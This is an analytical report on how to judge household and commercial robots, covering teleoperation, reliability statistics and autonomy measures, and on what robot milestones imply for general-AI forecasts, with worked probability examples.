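Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded 52% of the time at Holson's tasks, after the company had collected data for each one. Figure's robot succeeded 56% of the time in homes it had never seen. The BEHAVIOR runner-up succeeded 41% of the time in simulated homes, but it had practised every chore and mainly had to cope with objects in new positions. These rates are similar but measure different things. A headline that 11 of 15 challenges are complete means only that a robot has been filmed doing each of the 11 at least once.

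A film needs only one success. If a robot succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A genuine video of an autonomous robot doing a chore proves that the robot can do it, which can be important, as it was for tasks that seemed to need touch. But the video is almost no evidence of how often the robot succeeds. A robot that works 52% of the time has an 89% chance of producing a good video within three attempts, and one that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance within 20.

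Measuring a success rate takes many attempts, but they can all be made at one table. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human intervention. It was far more reliable than Figure's robot was in its 30 homes, but its result is weaker evidence of general capability than Figure's, because a robot that could only fold napkins might achieve it.

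To measure success in new places, testers also have to know what was in the training data and move the robot somewhere that wasn't, which is expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* attributes the high cost of testing real robots partly to the need for someone to put everything back after each attempt. RoboArena tries to share the work by having volunteers compare pairs of robot models, but some teams that signed up often failed to finish their assigned comparisons.

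None of these tests gave a robot an unannounced chore in an unfamiliar home with nobody coaching it. Figure's trial came closest in its choice of homes, and the Astra trials in using a model that hadn't been built for the job. Nobody has yet used a general-purpose model to control a real robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and published how often it succeeds.

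## What robots at work in homes and businesses show

By December 2026, robots were cleaning paying customers' homes. In some ways this comes closer to a strict test than any benchmark, because the homes and chores are ordinary. But people were controlling the robots much of the time, and customers often couldn't tell how much. Without that information, a clean kitchen is evidence only of what the robot and its operator can do together.

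Few humanoid robots work in homes. The investment bank Barclays estimates that companies deployed 15,000 humanoids in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. The best accounts of robots in homes come from a few reporters and customers.

### Tau Robotics in San Francisco

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, opened its cleaning service to the public in late July 2026, by invitation only. Its humanoids are about four and a half feet tall and have 3D-printed claws for hands. They vacuum, wipe counters, scrub toilets and take out the rubbish. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that Tau had eight of the robots and used most of them for development.

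Hiring one robot cost $30 an hour at first, and hiring two cost $60, according to *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026). Later reports give different prices. *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a November article, gives $60 for a weekly cleaning by two robots and $100 for a single visit. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) still gave $30 an hour in December. The weekly price matches that hourly rate if a visit still lasts an hour, since $60 for two robots is $30 each.

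Reports of what a robot costs also differ. CBS News says one costs $50,000 to make, while MarketWatch ran the headline *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026). At $30 an hour, a robot would have to work more than 1,600 hours to earn back even the lower figure, not counting its operator's wages.

Tau's founders have described the division of work between human operators and AI differently. Alexander Koch, the chief executive, told KTVU that an operator and AI jointly control each robot. He told CBS News that the robot doesn't know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that humans direct most of this. By November, co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl was saying that the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. A customer quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?* said a person had fully operated hers.

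These accounts may all be accurate. MeNow's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients* explains, based on Tau's answers to customers, that a supervisor can let the robot do a task autonomously and then take over again. A robot may vacuum a floor by itself after a person has decided which floor needs it. For many other tasks, such as making beds and folding laundry, the operator performs the movements and the robot copies them, so a well-made bed is almost no evidence of what the AI can do.

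The most useful account of a visit comes from an MIT Technology Review reporter who booked without at first identifying as a journalist, so Tau had no reason to prepare specially. According to Newsroom America's summary, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote controller's equipment. Tau waived the charge and offered another visit, which went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

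If Weinzierl's explanation is right, the first visit also shows how much the robot depended on its operator. A robot that could clean by itself would have carried on when the operator's equipment failed.

Other customers were more satisfied. Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet* relays a USA Today interview with a woman whose robot made her bed, cleaned the bathroom and vacuumed. It was slower than a human cleaner, but she didn't have to clean again. Kurir also reports that the two robots in MarketWatch's October test did fairly well at vacuuming, dusting and washing floors, but had much more trouble loading the dishwasher. The robots were probably steered by an operator who knows how to load one, so the most likely causes are the claws, the controls and the missing sense of touch.

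Tau had cleaned more than 50 homes by early September and completed a couple of hundred cleanings by early November, or about 14 a week. Koch plans to reach 1,000 a week in San Francisco by 2027, roughly 70 times as many. If Tau still sends two robots for an hour each and gives each robot its own operator, 1,000 cleanings will take 2,000 operator hours a week, or 50 full-time operators. Outsiders could therefore use the number of operators Tau employs to estimate how much the robots do on their own. If Tau reached 1,000 cleanings a week with ten operators, the robots would have to be doing most of the work.

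Another San Francisco start-up, Gatsby, charges a flat $150 for a cleaning that typically takes about three hours. Fox News' *Humanoid robot cleans first US apartment* reports that one visit lasted from 8:42 to 11:47 a.m., with no human cleaner in the home. Gatsby describes routine work as autonomous and says remote operators can handle harder tasks. How impressive this is depends on which tasks Gatsby considers routine.

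### A robot and a housekeeper in Shenzhen

The Chinese company X Square Robot sends a person along with its robot, which makes the human help easier to see. The Straits Times' *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home* describes a three-hour visit to a flat in Shenzhen that cost 149 yuan (about $20). The robot, Quanta X1 Pro, has two arms on a wheeled base. It came with a housekeeper, who did most of the cleaning, and an engineer, who told the reporter that the robot worked mostly autonomously.

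| Chore | What the reporter saw |
|---|---|
| Straighten two dining chairs | The robot did it |
| Put two pairs of shoes on a rack | It dropped one pair, adjusted its grip and succeeded on the second try |
| Fold four pieces of laundry | Trousers and a cardigan took nearly nine minutes each, and blouses about half as long |
| Clear rubbish from the tables | It threw away a sweet wrapper and a leaflet in two separate trips, and left an empty medicine box |
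| Wipe the dining table | It wiped with a damp cloth but pushed the detergent aside and left crumbs |
| Take the full bag out of the bin | It failed, and the engineer finished the job |

The engineer also helped the robot over the raised threshold of the flat, twice fixed a loose wire on its arm, and adjusted its internet connection. Counting the bin bag, the engineer intervened at least five times in three hours. Only one intervention involved a chore, but the others mattered just as much to the result. The robot could not have entered the flat without the engineer's help.

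Two of the smaller incidents are better evidence about the AI than the finished chores. The robot noticed that it had dropped the shoes and changed its grip, so it could recover from at least one kind of error. The reporter also added a chore outside the robot's usual repertoire, wiping the table, to see what would happen. The robot used the cloth more or less correctly but didn't understand what the detergent was for, so it partly passed a very small test of transfer.

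The robot tidied the living room while the housekeeper cleaned the rest of the flat. She also washed the dishes, because the robot's hands aren't waterproof. She questioned how much the robot had really done.

X Square says its robots have worked in nearly 200 homes. A cleaning costs the same with or without the robot, and the company wants the data more than the money. The bookings therefore show that customers are curious about the robot, or at least willing to have it in their homes, but not that they would pay extra for it.

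### Robots for sale

1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that American deliveries were due to begin in 2026, and SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that customers elsewhere would wait until at least 2027.

A Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO around the time of the launch. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Fortune (2025) notes that none of this was autonomous. The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* describes a separate demonstration in which the robot walked through a dining room and kitchen by itself, while a technician guided its hands and spoke for it. So NEO, too, could walk on its own before it could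 reliably handle objects. Even with a technician in control, it might drop a cup, according to Scholastic, and it struggled with a fridge door when the Wi-Fi was unsteady.

Early buyers of 1X's NEO robot can expect it to do only basic tasks alone. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that in early 2026 NEO probably couldn't handle tasks longer than about 30 seconds. For other chores, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot with a headset. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, has said that NEO would do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first.

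Owners of 1X's NEO can tell fairly easily when a person has taken over, because rings of light around the robot's ears change colour whenever an expert is connected. If thirty owners recorded every chore and every colour change for a month, their records would be better evidence about NEO's autonomy than any film from the company.

Isaac 0, a narrower machine from Weave Robotics, needs much less help. It stands in one place and folds laundry. It costs $7,999 and takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load, according to RoboHorizon's *This $8,000 Robot Folds Your Laundry... With a Little Human Help* (2026). It can't fold bedsheets, large blankets or clothes that are inside out. When it gets stuck, a remote operator takes over for five to ten seconds. BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots* reports that there were seven Isaacs around San Francisco and that one folded a T-shirt in 90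 seconds, several times faster than Quanta folded a blouse.

Isaac also shows that the percentage of time a robot works autonomously can be misleading, because it doesn't show how often the robot needs help. Suppose a load takes an hour and an operator steps in ten times, for ten seconds each. The robot has worked autonomously for 97% of the time, but without help it would have got stuck on the first of those ten garments and might have gone no further.

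Several other companies are developing robots for homes, including Sunday with its wheeled robot Memo and UniX AI with Panther. The Chinese company GigaAI planned to put its first 100 SeeLight S1 robots in its employees' homes, according to Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*. It would then begin a free trial in Wuhan in the first half of 2027. Employees can report faults in useful detail, but they know what the robot is good at and may forgive more than a customer would.

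Figure's robots have worked in 30 unfamiliar homes, but only for the company's own evaluation, not as a service. Demonstrations of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, show less about housework than about why it matters whether a person is controlling the robot. At an event in October 2024, the robots served drinks and chatted with guests. SMARTmania reports that people were controlling some of this remotely, which Elon Musk didn't mention on stage. In December 2025, a Tesla robot collapsed on camera, apparently because its operator had disconnected.

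### Towels, toilets and other work in businesses

Businesses can give a robot the same job all day, which households rarely do. Rivière and Denain found that companies already used robots commercially for navigation, such as carrying goods around warehouses, but not for most household or industrial tasks. Folding is a partial exception, as Dyna Robotics has offered its folding robots to businesses such as hotels and laundries, where they can fold piles of towels or napkins.

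Dyna's 24-hour napkin-folding run shows why a slow, imperfect robot can make commercial sense for a hotel, provided that it is cheap and keeps working unsupervised. The robot took about 100 seconds to fold each napkin and got about five wrong, which an employee can refold in a minute or so.

A year of folding towels in a laundry would be strong evidence of reliability but not of transfer, because the towels come in a few sizes and arrive at the same table. Cleaning commercial toilets, which Loki Robotics is trying to automate, is somewhat harder because dirt turns up in different places and the robot has to reach around fixtures. But the washrooms in one office building are often nearly identical, and the manager can close each one while the robot works.

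In either job, an unplanned change would be the most informative event. If the hotel switched to a thicker towel and the robot kept folding, that would be a small but real case of transfer. Needing an engineer to visit and collect new demonstrations would mean the robot had learned to fold only the old towel.

### What sales and bookings leave out

Sales figures measure demand for a robot at a given price, which depends on advertising, curiosity and how much money investors are willing to lose, as well as on what the robot can do. The price may not reflect the cost of the service. MarketWatch reports that Tau sets its prices with data collection in mind, offering cheap cleaning in exchange for using the customer's home to train its robots.

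Four other measures would be better evidence of capability. The first is how many hours the robot works with nobody steering it or choosing its next task. Hours when a supervisor watches without intervening can count, but only if the company also reports the second measure, the number of interventions per hour. This measure should separate advice such as "start with the sink" from steering the arms and from physical rescues like the one at the threshold in Shenzhen.

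First-visit success is the share of chores that a robot completes alone the first time it enters a home. Later visits are weaker evidence that its skills transfer to new homes, because its training data may include recordings from the first visit. Recovery from errors is the share of its own mistakes that a robot detects and corrects without help, as Quanta did with the dropped shoes.

The earlier example of a 20-step chore also shows why customer satisfaction can't replace these figures. If a robot gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can't repair its own errors, it finishes the chore alone with probability *p*^20. If an operator repairs every failed step, the chore always gets finished, but it takes an average of 20 × (1 − *p*) interventions.

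| Success at each step | Chores finished alone | Interventions in a day of ten chores, if an operator repairs every error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 10 |
| 99% | 82% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1 every five days |

With an operator standing by, all three robots finish every chore, so their customers might give them the same reviews. But one person could probably look after dozens of robots of the third kind and far fewer of the first, so the company's staffing needs would be very different.

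The steps of a real chore aren't equally hard, and one step often causes most of the failures, as with the overfull bag in Shenzhen. Errors also affect later steps, so a robot that puts the first plate in crooked may have trouble with the next five.

A robot with a high success rate can still be a poor household servant. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Taking on the Hard Problems in Manipulation* (2019), a researcher asked what would happen if a robot that loaded the dishwasher broke a dish once a week. If the household used 20 dishes a day, the robot would still handle 99.3% of them safely. The same researcher imagined a robot throwing away a mug that a child had painted for her father, because the robot didn't recognise it as a mug. The success rate would count this as one failure among 140 dishes, which would seriously understate how much the loss mattered to the family.

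### How many visits would be enough

Rare failures take a long time to rule out. If a robot completes 300 visits without a failure, the 3/*n* rule puts its failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A robot that failed on 1% of visits would have slightly less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

Tau's couple of hundred cleanings would not have been enough even if all had gone perfectly, since 200 flawless visits support only the claim that fewer than 1.5% of visits fail. At least one visit, MIT Technology Review's first, clearly failed. The visits also tested robots and operators working together, so they can't establish how often the robots would fail alone.

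The calculation assumes that the visits are independent and that the robot stays the same. Three hundred visits are good evidence about the next home if each was to a different home, but much weaker if they were ten visits to each of 30 homes. If engineers retrain the robot halfway through, strictly speaking the count should start again. Someone also has to define failure in advance, because a dripping tap may be a nuisance in one home and an expensive leak in another.

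A limit of 1% is too high for injuries. If each visit carried a 1% chance of injury, a household with weekly visits would have a 65% chance of at least one injury in two years. To show with the same confidence that injuries happen on fewer than one visit in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 visits without an injury. That would take almost six years at the 1,000 cleanings a week that Koch hopes for.

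### Who lets the robots in

Companies therefore have to decide whether a robot is safe enough long before they can show it statistically. Ken Goldberg, the roboticist, told CBS News that humanoids look nimble but are quite heavy. One that falls may hit someone nearby as it thrashes about trying to get up, and its grippers can pinch. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he said. Koch says Tau's technicians watch for people coming too close and can make the robot lie down.

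GigaAI, by contrast, is giving priority in its Wuhan trial to families with old people, children or pets. This may be reasonable, because its robot has wheels, which make it less likely to fall than one with legs, and sensors that are supposed to stop it the instant it touches a child or pet. NEO, for comparison, weighs only 30 kilograms and has a soft body. But someone other than GigaAI needs to test GigaAI's sensors before parents rely on them.

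Hackers are another danger. Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) reports that sceptics in the industry think hackers could use a household robot to gain physical access to a house. A hacked humanoid could unlock the front door, for example.

The number of homes a robot works in can make it look more or less capable than it is. A company might keep a very capable robot out of homes with toddlers because it weighs too much or because no insurer will cover it. 1X has initially blocked NEO from cooking, so its use in early customers' homes won't show whether it can cook. A clumsy robot, meanwhile, can enter thousands of homes if a person supervises it closely enough.

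Privacy also affects the results, though less obviously. Tau's robots record continuously through cameras on their heads and wrists, with their microphones off. KTVU reports that the company trains its models on the footage without blurring faces, and keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete it. If Tau has already trained a model on a recording, it can leave that recording out of future training but can't remove what the model learned. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter.

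Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in. MarketWatch's reporter left both closed and didn't let the robots into her laundry hamper. Before they arrived, she put away her post and taped paper over photographs of herself. These are sensible choices for customers to have, but they make the robots' work easier by removing some of the clutter and putting some of the hardest rooms and objects off limits.

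Koch himself says many people would never want a camera in the house. Those who book a robot are probably more patient and fonder of gadgets than average. One of Tau's customers told Min that the robot's stumbling was almost endearing, "a little bit like watching a child". A fair test would include homes that nobody had tidied beforehand and people who find the stumbling less charming.

### The figures outsiders would need

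Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* points out that a television report on the service gave neither fleet numbers nor any measure of autonomy. Waymo has shown with its taxis that a company can publish its rides and still keep its interventions to itself. For outsiders to judge whether household robots are improving, a company would have to publish the following every few months, for each version of its software:

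- Visits and distinct homes, including visits that it cancelled or cut short, with first visits listed separately.
- Chores attempted and chores completed with no human help, by type of chore, with the time each took.
- Hours worked unassisted, and interventions per hour, divided into advice, remote steering and physical rescue.
- Errors that the robot repaired itself, as a share of all its errors.
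- Operators on duty for each working robot.
- Breakages, falls and injuries.
- Rooms, chores and households that the company or the customer excluded.

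## What robot milestones say about forecasts of general AI

Even if every robot company published those figures, forecasters would still disagree about how to interpret them, because forecasters define general AI differently. A robot that loads dishwashers in unfamiliar homes would meet part of some definitions but would be only indirect evidence of general AI under others.

### Definitions with and without a robot

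Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, and only one of them involves a robot. To settle Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a single system must be able to do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to catch it out.
- Answer exam questions in many academic subjects, with an average accuracy of at least 90%.
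- Solve programming problems of the kind employers set in job interviews.
- Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, given suitable arms and written instructions. One demonstration is enough.

The other question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), leaves out robots. It requires a system to pass an easier Turing test, solve sentence puzzles that depend on common sense, and score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The system must also learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

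On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions gave median dates of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. The four-year gap can't be attributed to the robot requirement alone, because the general question also has a much harder conversation test and the weakly general question has obstacles of its own. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, a betting market on the weakly general milestone, one trader bet against reaching it by the deadline because of the video game and the requirement for a unified system. The weakly general question's SAT requirement also allows fewer than ten past exams in the training data, and data drawn from much of the web almost certainly contains more.

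These details may explain an odd trend. At the end of August 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI was April 2027. Over the next eleven months, that date slipped by 16 months even though models improved greatly. The median for general AI moved by only about three months over roughly the same period. The gap between the two medians therefore shrank by about a year, probably not because of progress in robotics.

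Nor does the model car add a fixed delay. One system has to meet every requirement, so

date of general AI = latest of the dates on which such a system could meet each requirement

The model car assembly task delays the resolution of the Metaculus question only if it is the last requirement to be met. AI systems can already handle the exam questions and the programming, so the car and the two-hour conversation are probably the main obstacles left. Metaculus could measure how much the car task affects the forecast by asking the same forecasters the same question without it.

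The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition of general AI that counts only non-physical tasks, so a robot's physical abilities can't help meet it. A commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026.

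| Definition | Physical requirement | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | None | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | None | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The forecast date for the definition that includes a robot is some 15 years earlier than the date for the Institute's definition, which doesn't include one. Much of the difference must come from the Institute's requirement of near-expert work in every desk job, and from asking different people. The Institute's dates also apply only if general AI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that general AI exists, so the date by which experts consider it more likely than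 not is later than 2050, perhaps in the late 2050s.

FutureSearch, which tracks how individual researchers' forecasts change, uses a definition that covers only "purely cognitive labor". Under definitions like this one and the Institute's, a household robot's success matters to a forecast only if it reveals something about AI that desk work doesn't.

### Brooks's predictions and his own scoring

In January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every year since. Most give the earliest year something could happen. The table shows the robot predictions most relevant here, with his assessment from mid-2026.

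| Prediction | Earliest date | Brooks's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that gets around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet, so the product dates are in "real danger" |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
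| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration 2025, in use 2028 | No plausible demonstration; second date called early as correct |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Still open |

This is a good record, but a prediction that something won't happen before a certain year can fail only if it happens sooner. A forecaster who had predicted "not before 2100" for every item would have made no errors so far. Brooks's list is more useful because he chose dates he considered realistic, and he admits that several were too optimistic. He expected the shortage of care workers to prompt governments to fund the basic research needed for eldercare robots, and they didn't.

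Brooks also decides what counts as meeting a milestone. In his January 2026 scorecard, he accepted that a few laboratories had demonstrated robots for single eldercare tasks. By the middle of the year, he wrote that nobody had a solid demonstration of even one, meaning one that works repeatedly. Both statements can be true, but a less strict judge might have given partial credit. He also dismisses the homes in humanoid videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure's trial in 30 real homes partly addresses that complaint, but a robot can tidy a living room without climbing a step to reach it.

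### Folding laundry

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as the typical clothing-shop employee. The median answer was a 50% chance by about 2022. Four years after that date, robots fold T-shirts reliably but much more slowly than a shop assistant, so the forecast was roughly right only if speed is ignored.

The researchers weren't consistently optimistic about robots, as the same survey was too pessimistic about a robot outrunning people over five kilometres. Their forecast for mathematics was much less accurate. They gave an even chance that by about 2050 AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian university students. Judging by the research-level problems that models solved in 2026, AI has very probably passed that standard more than 20 years early.

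The laundry milestone was also weaker evidence of progress toward general AI than it looked in 2016. Benjie Holson explains in IEEE Spectrum that basic folding is in a "sweet spot" for current techniques, and warns against concluding that AI that can fold laundry can do anything. A robot that met the standard tomorrow would be faster than today's robots but might be no more generally capable.

### Holson's revised forecast

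Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but he told Scientific American in 2026 that he now thinks they are at least six years away. Experts rarely change their forecasts this much in public, and Holson said he did so because useful work in a human space had become plausible, even if only as a demonstration, much sooner than he had expected.

His new figure still depends on how quickly a demonstration becomes a product. He gives the example of Waymo, which was driving on public roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024. That delay was about 15 years, or about 11 if measured to the opening of Waymo's public service in Phoenix. If the demonstrations of 2025 correspond to Waymo's early drives, the same delays would put home robots on the market between 2036 and 2040. Six years is therefore a minimum, which assumes that household robots will develop faster than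 driverless taxis did.

Holson and Brooks both work at Robust.AI, a company that makes warehouse robots. At work they see much the same evidence, but Holson cut his forecast by more than half while Brooks thinks his own dates were too early. They disagree partly because they are forecasting different machines. Holson has in mind a useful machine and favours robots on wheels, whereas Brooks's robot has to manage steps.

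### Forecasts from robot makers and investors

Predicting early dates helps robot makers attract investors and staff. According to Fortune (2026), Elon Musk aims to sell Tesla's Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, though he has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow". Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, predicted in December 2025 that physical AI would automate large parts of factory work within five to ten years. Arm would benefit too, because robots need chips.

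The boldest claim in Brooks's January scorecard comes from the chief executive of a humanoid robot company, who expects humanoids to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That is about 13 million robots, or nearly 900 times the 15,000 humanoids that Barclays estimates companies deployed in 2025.

Robot makers are more believable when they argue against their own interests. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article from December 2025 in which several tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, which makes the laundry robot Isaac, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, a hand-held computer that was one of Apple's best-known failures. Speakers at Davos were more positive about the industry as a whole, but the World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026) still acknowledges that home robots need further advances.

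Some forecasts are hard to learn from because a narrow machine could fulfil them. In 2015 Juniper Research predicted that more than one in ten American households would own a consumer robot by the end of the decade. In *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*, Siegel (2015) asked what the robots would look like and what they would really do. Sales of robot vacuums probably made the prediction roughly right.

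A newer forecast has a similar weakness. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot costing less than $20,000 and able to learn new tasks from video will be commercially available before 2030. The NEO robot already sells for $20,000, so the price condition is nearly met. The question's headline condition doesn't specify how well the robot has to do the tasks or how often a person may help.

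In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also included household robots in a scenario for "slow progress" in AI by the end of 2030. In that scenario, robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people and need consistent surroundings and occasional human guidance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that this is extremely aggressive for the survey's slowest scenario. That may be true of the scenario as a whole, but its household part now looks modest. By the end of 2026, robots had done both chores in some form, though usually with more than occasional guidance.

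### The same model at mathematics and at chores

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, and its hardest tier is research-level. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

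The agent that used Astra to control a simulated household robot completed 37% of its chores. An ordinary adult would do very well at the chores but get almost none of the mathematics right.

Progress in software shows a similar gap. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task takes a skilled person and how often a model completes it. In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take people 3.1 hours with an 80% success rate. Less than three weeks earlier, the best figure had been 1.5 hours. The Institute's experts had predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

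In Stanford's household simulation, by contrast, a typical chore takes a person about six minutes, and the runner-up in the 2026 competition fully completed 41% of its runs. Models were handling software tasks that take people about 30 times as long as the chores, with twice the success rate. This comparison is rough because it involves different systems, and because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and a computer can score them, which makes it easier to train models on similar ones. But no plausible correction for these differences would close the gap.

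### Whether general capability is still missing

One explanation is that the models lack general capability, and that housework exposes this better than mathematics does. Brooks points out that children of three or four can find their way around a cluttered house that is new to them, and that by four they can open a door with an unfamiliar handle and close it safely behind them. Similarly, Understanding AI says most of Holson's challenges would be trivial for an eight-year-old. GESDA, a Swiss foundation that tracks emerging science, considers it unresolved how a robot could keep learning throughout its life or come to share meanings with people.

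Butter-Bench is the strongest evidence for this view, because the errand needed no hands and the best model of 2025 still scored far below people. If a 2026 model with the same controls came close to the human score, the view would lose much of its support.

### Whether robots mainly lack data and hands

A second explanation is that AI is already fairly general but has had too little physical practice. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) lists the role of data among the most important current developments in robotics. Robots can practise thousands of times faster in simulation than in the physical world, but a task that is easy in a simulator can fail in reality because of friction, soft materials or odd lighting, as another Scientific American article explains.

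For many chores, robots seem to be limited less by their hands than by a lack of data, since people can do these chores by controlling the same robots remotely. But a human operator has both general capability and decades of practice at handling objects, so this doesn't show which of the two the robots' software lacks.

The disagreement is therefore about how to interpret the need for so much data. A system that needs thousands of new recordings for each new kind of chore isn't generally capable at housework. But if more recordings eventually broaden what robots can do, as more text did for language models, the gap will have been mostly a shortage of data.

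Forecasters who dismiss every robot failure as a hardware or data problem can't consistently treat each success as a sign that general AI is near. If the absence of household robots is weak evidence against general AI because it reflects a lack of data, their arrival will also be weak evidence for it, because it may show only that someone paid for the data.

### Whether AI research will close the gap

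A third explanation is that robots are behind, but AI itself will fix the problem. If models can do much of the work of AI researchers, they might invent learning methods that need far fewer demonstrations, or simulators that match reality more closely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts believe such improvements would speed up further improvements and lead to an explosion of capabilities.

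Nobody knows how strong this effect would be. METR (2025) reports on a pilot survey in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would follow if AI reached various levels of research ability. It describes significant disagreement about how to interpret such results. With so few participants, the survey was more useful for identifying disagreements than for settling them.

Robotics also has delays that better software can't remove. A robot learning to wash glasses in a real kitchen has to practice in real time, however good its designer is. Even after a sudden leap in robots' abilities, someone would still have to manufacture the machines, as Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*. Brooks says that getting a system to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying its first few dozen customers.

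If this explanation is right, capable household robots will arrive some years after general AI. Forecasters who waited for the robots before changing their minds would do so too late, and years of disappointing robots would be almost no evidence against general AI.

The experiments so far give some support to each explanation. The gains from adding data are too large for missing capability to be the only explanation, and a lack of practice at gripping does not easily explain Butter-Bench's failures. The claim about automated research is mostly a prediction, so robot results from 2026 can hardly test it.

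### Updating a forecast

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the operators. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that general AI, defined by mental work alone, will arrive within ten years. A company then announces that its robots are cleaning a thousand homes. The forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of this happening by now if general AI is near and a 30% chance if it isn't. The calculation uses odds:

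odds before = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

odds after = 0.25 × (0.60 / 0.30) = 0.50

probability after = 0.50 / 1.50 = 33%

The forecaster then learns that remote operators do most of the difficult work. A company could hire such operators whether or not general AI is near, so the probabilities should have been closer to 50% and 45%. The odds become 0.25 × (0.50 / 0.45) = 0.28, and the forecast rises only to about 22%.

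If the company misses its target, the forecaster uses the chances of failure, which in the original case are 40% if general AI is near and 70% if it isn't. The odds fall to 0.25 × (0.40 / 0.70) = 0.14, and the forecast drops to 12.5%. The table adds two more milestones.

| Milestone | Chance if general AI is near | Chance if it isn't | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
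| A thousand homes, few operators | 60% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
| A thousand homes, many operators | 50% | 45% | 22% | 18.5% |
| A strict test in unfamiliar homes, passed by next year | 20% | 2% | 71% | 17% |
| Humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030 | 2% | 1% | 33% | 19.8% |

The strict test shows why success and failure can affect a forecast very differently. Few people would expect a robot to pass it by next year even if general AI were near, so a failure would lower the forecast by only three percentage points, while a pass would more than triple it. Almost nobody expects the target in the last row to be met, so missing it would barely change the forecast, though it would be evidence about how reliable the chief executive's promises are.

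The effects of success and failure on a forecast always balance when weighted by their probabilities. In the first row, the overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 36%. The forecast has a 36% chance of rising to 33% and a 64% chance of falling to 12.5%, which average out to the original 20%. Anyone who would raise a forecast after a success must therefore lower it after a failure, though perhaps by much less.

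The effect of a missed milestone on the forecast also depends on why it was missed. If an insurer refuses to cover the robots or the company runs out of money, the failure was about as likely whether or not general AI is close, so the forecast should stay near 20%.

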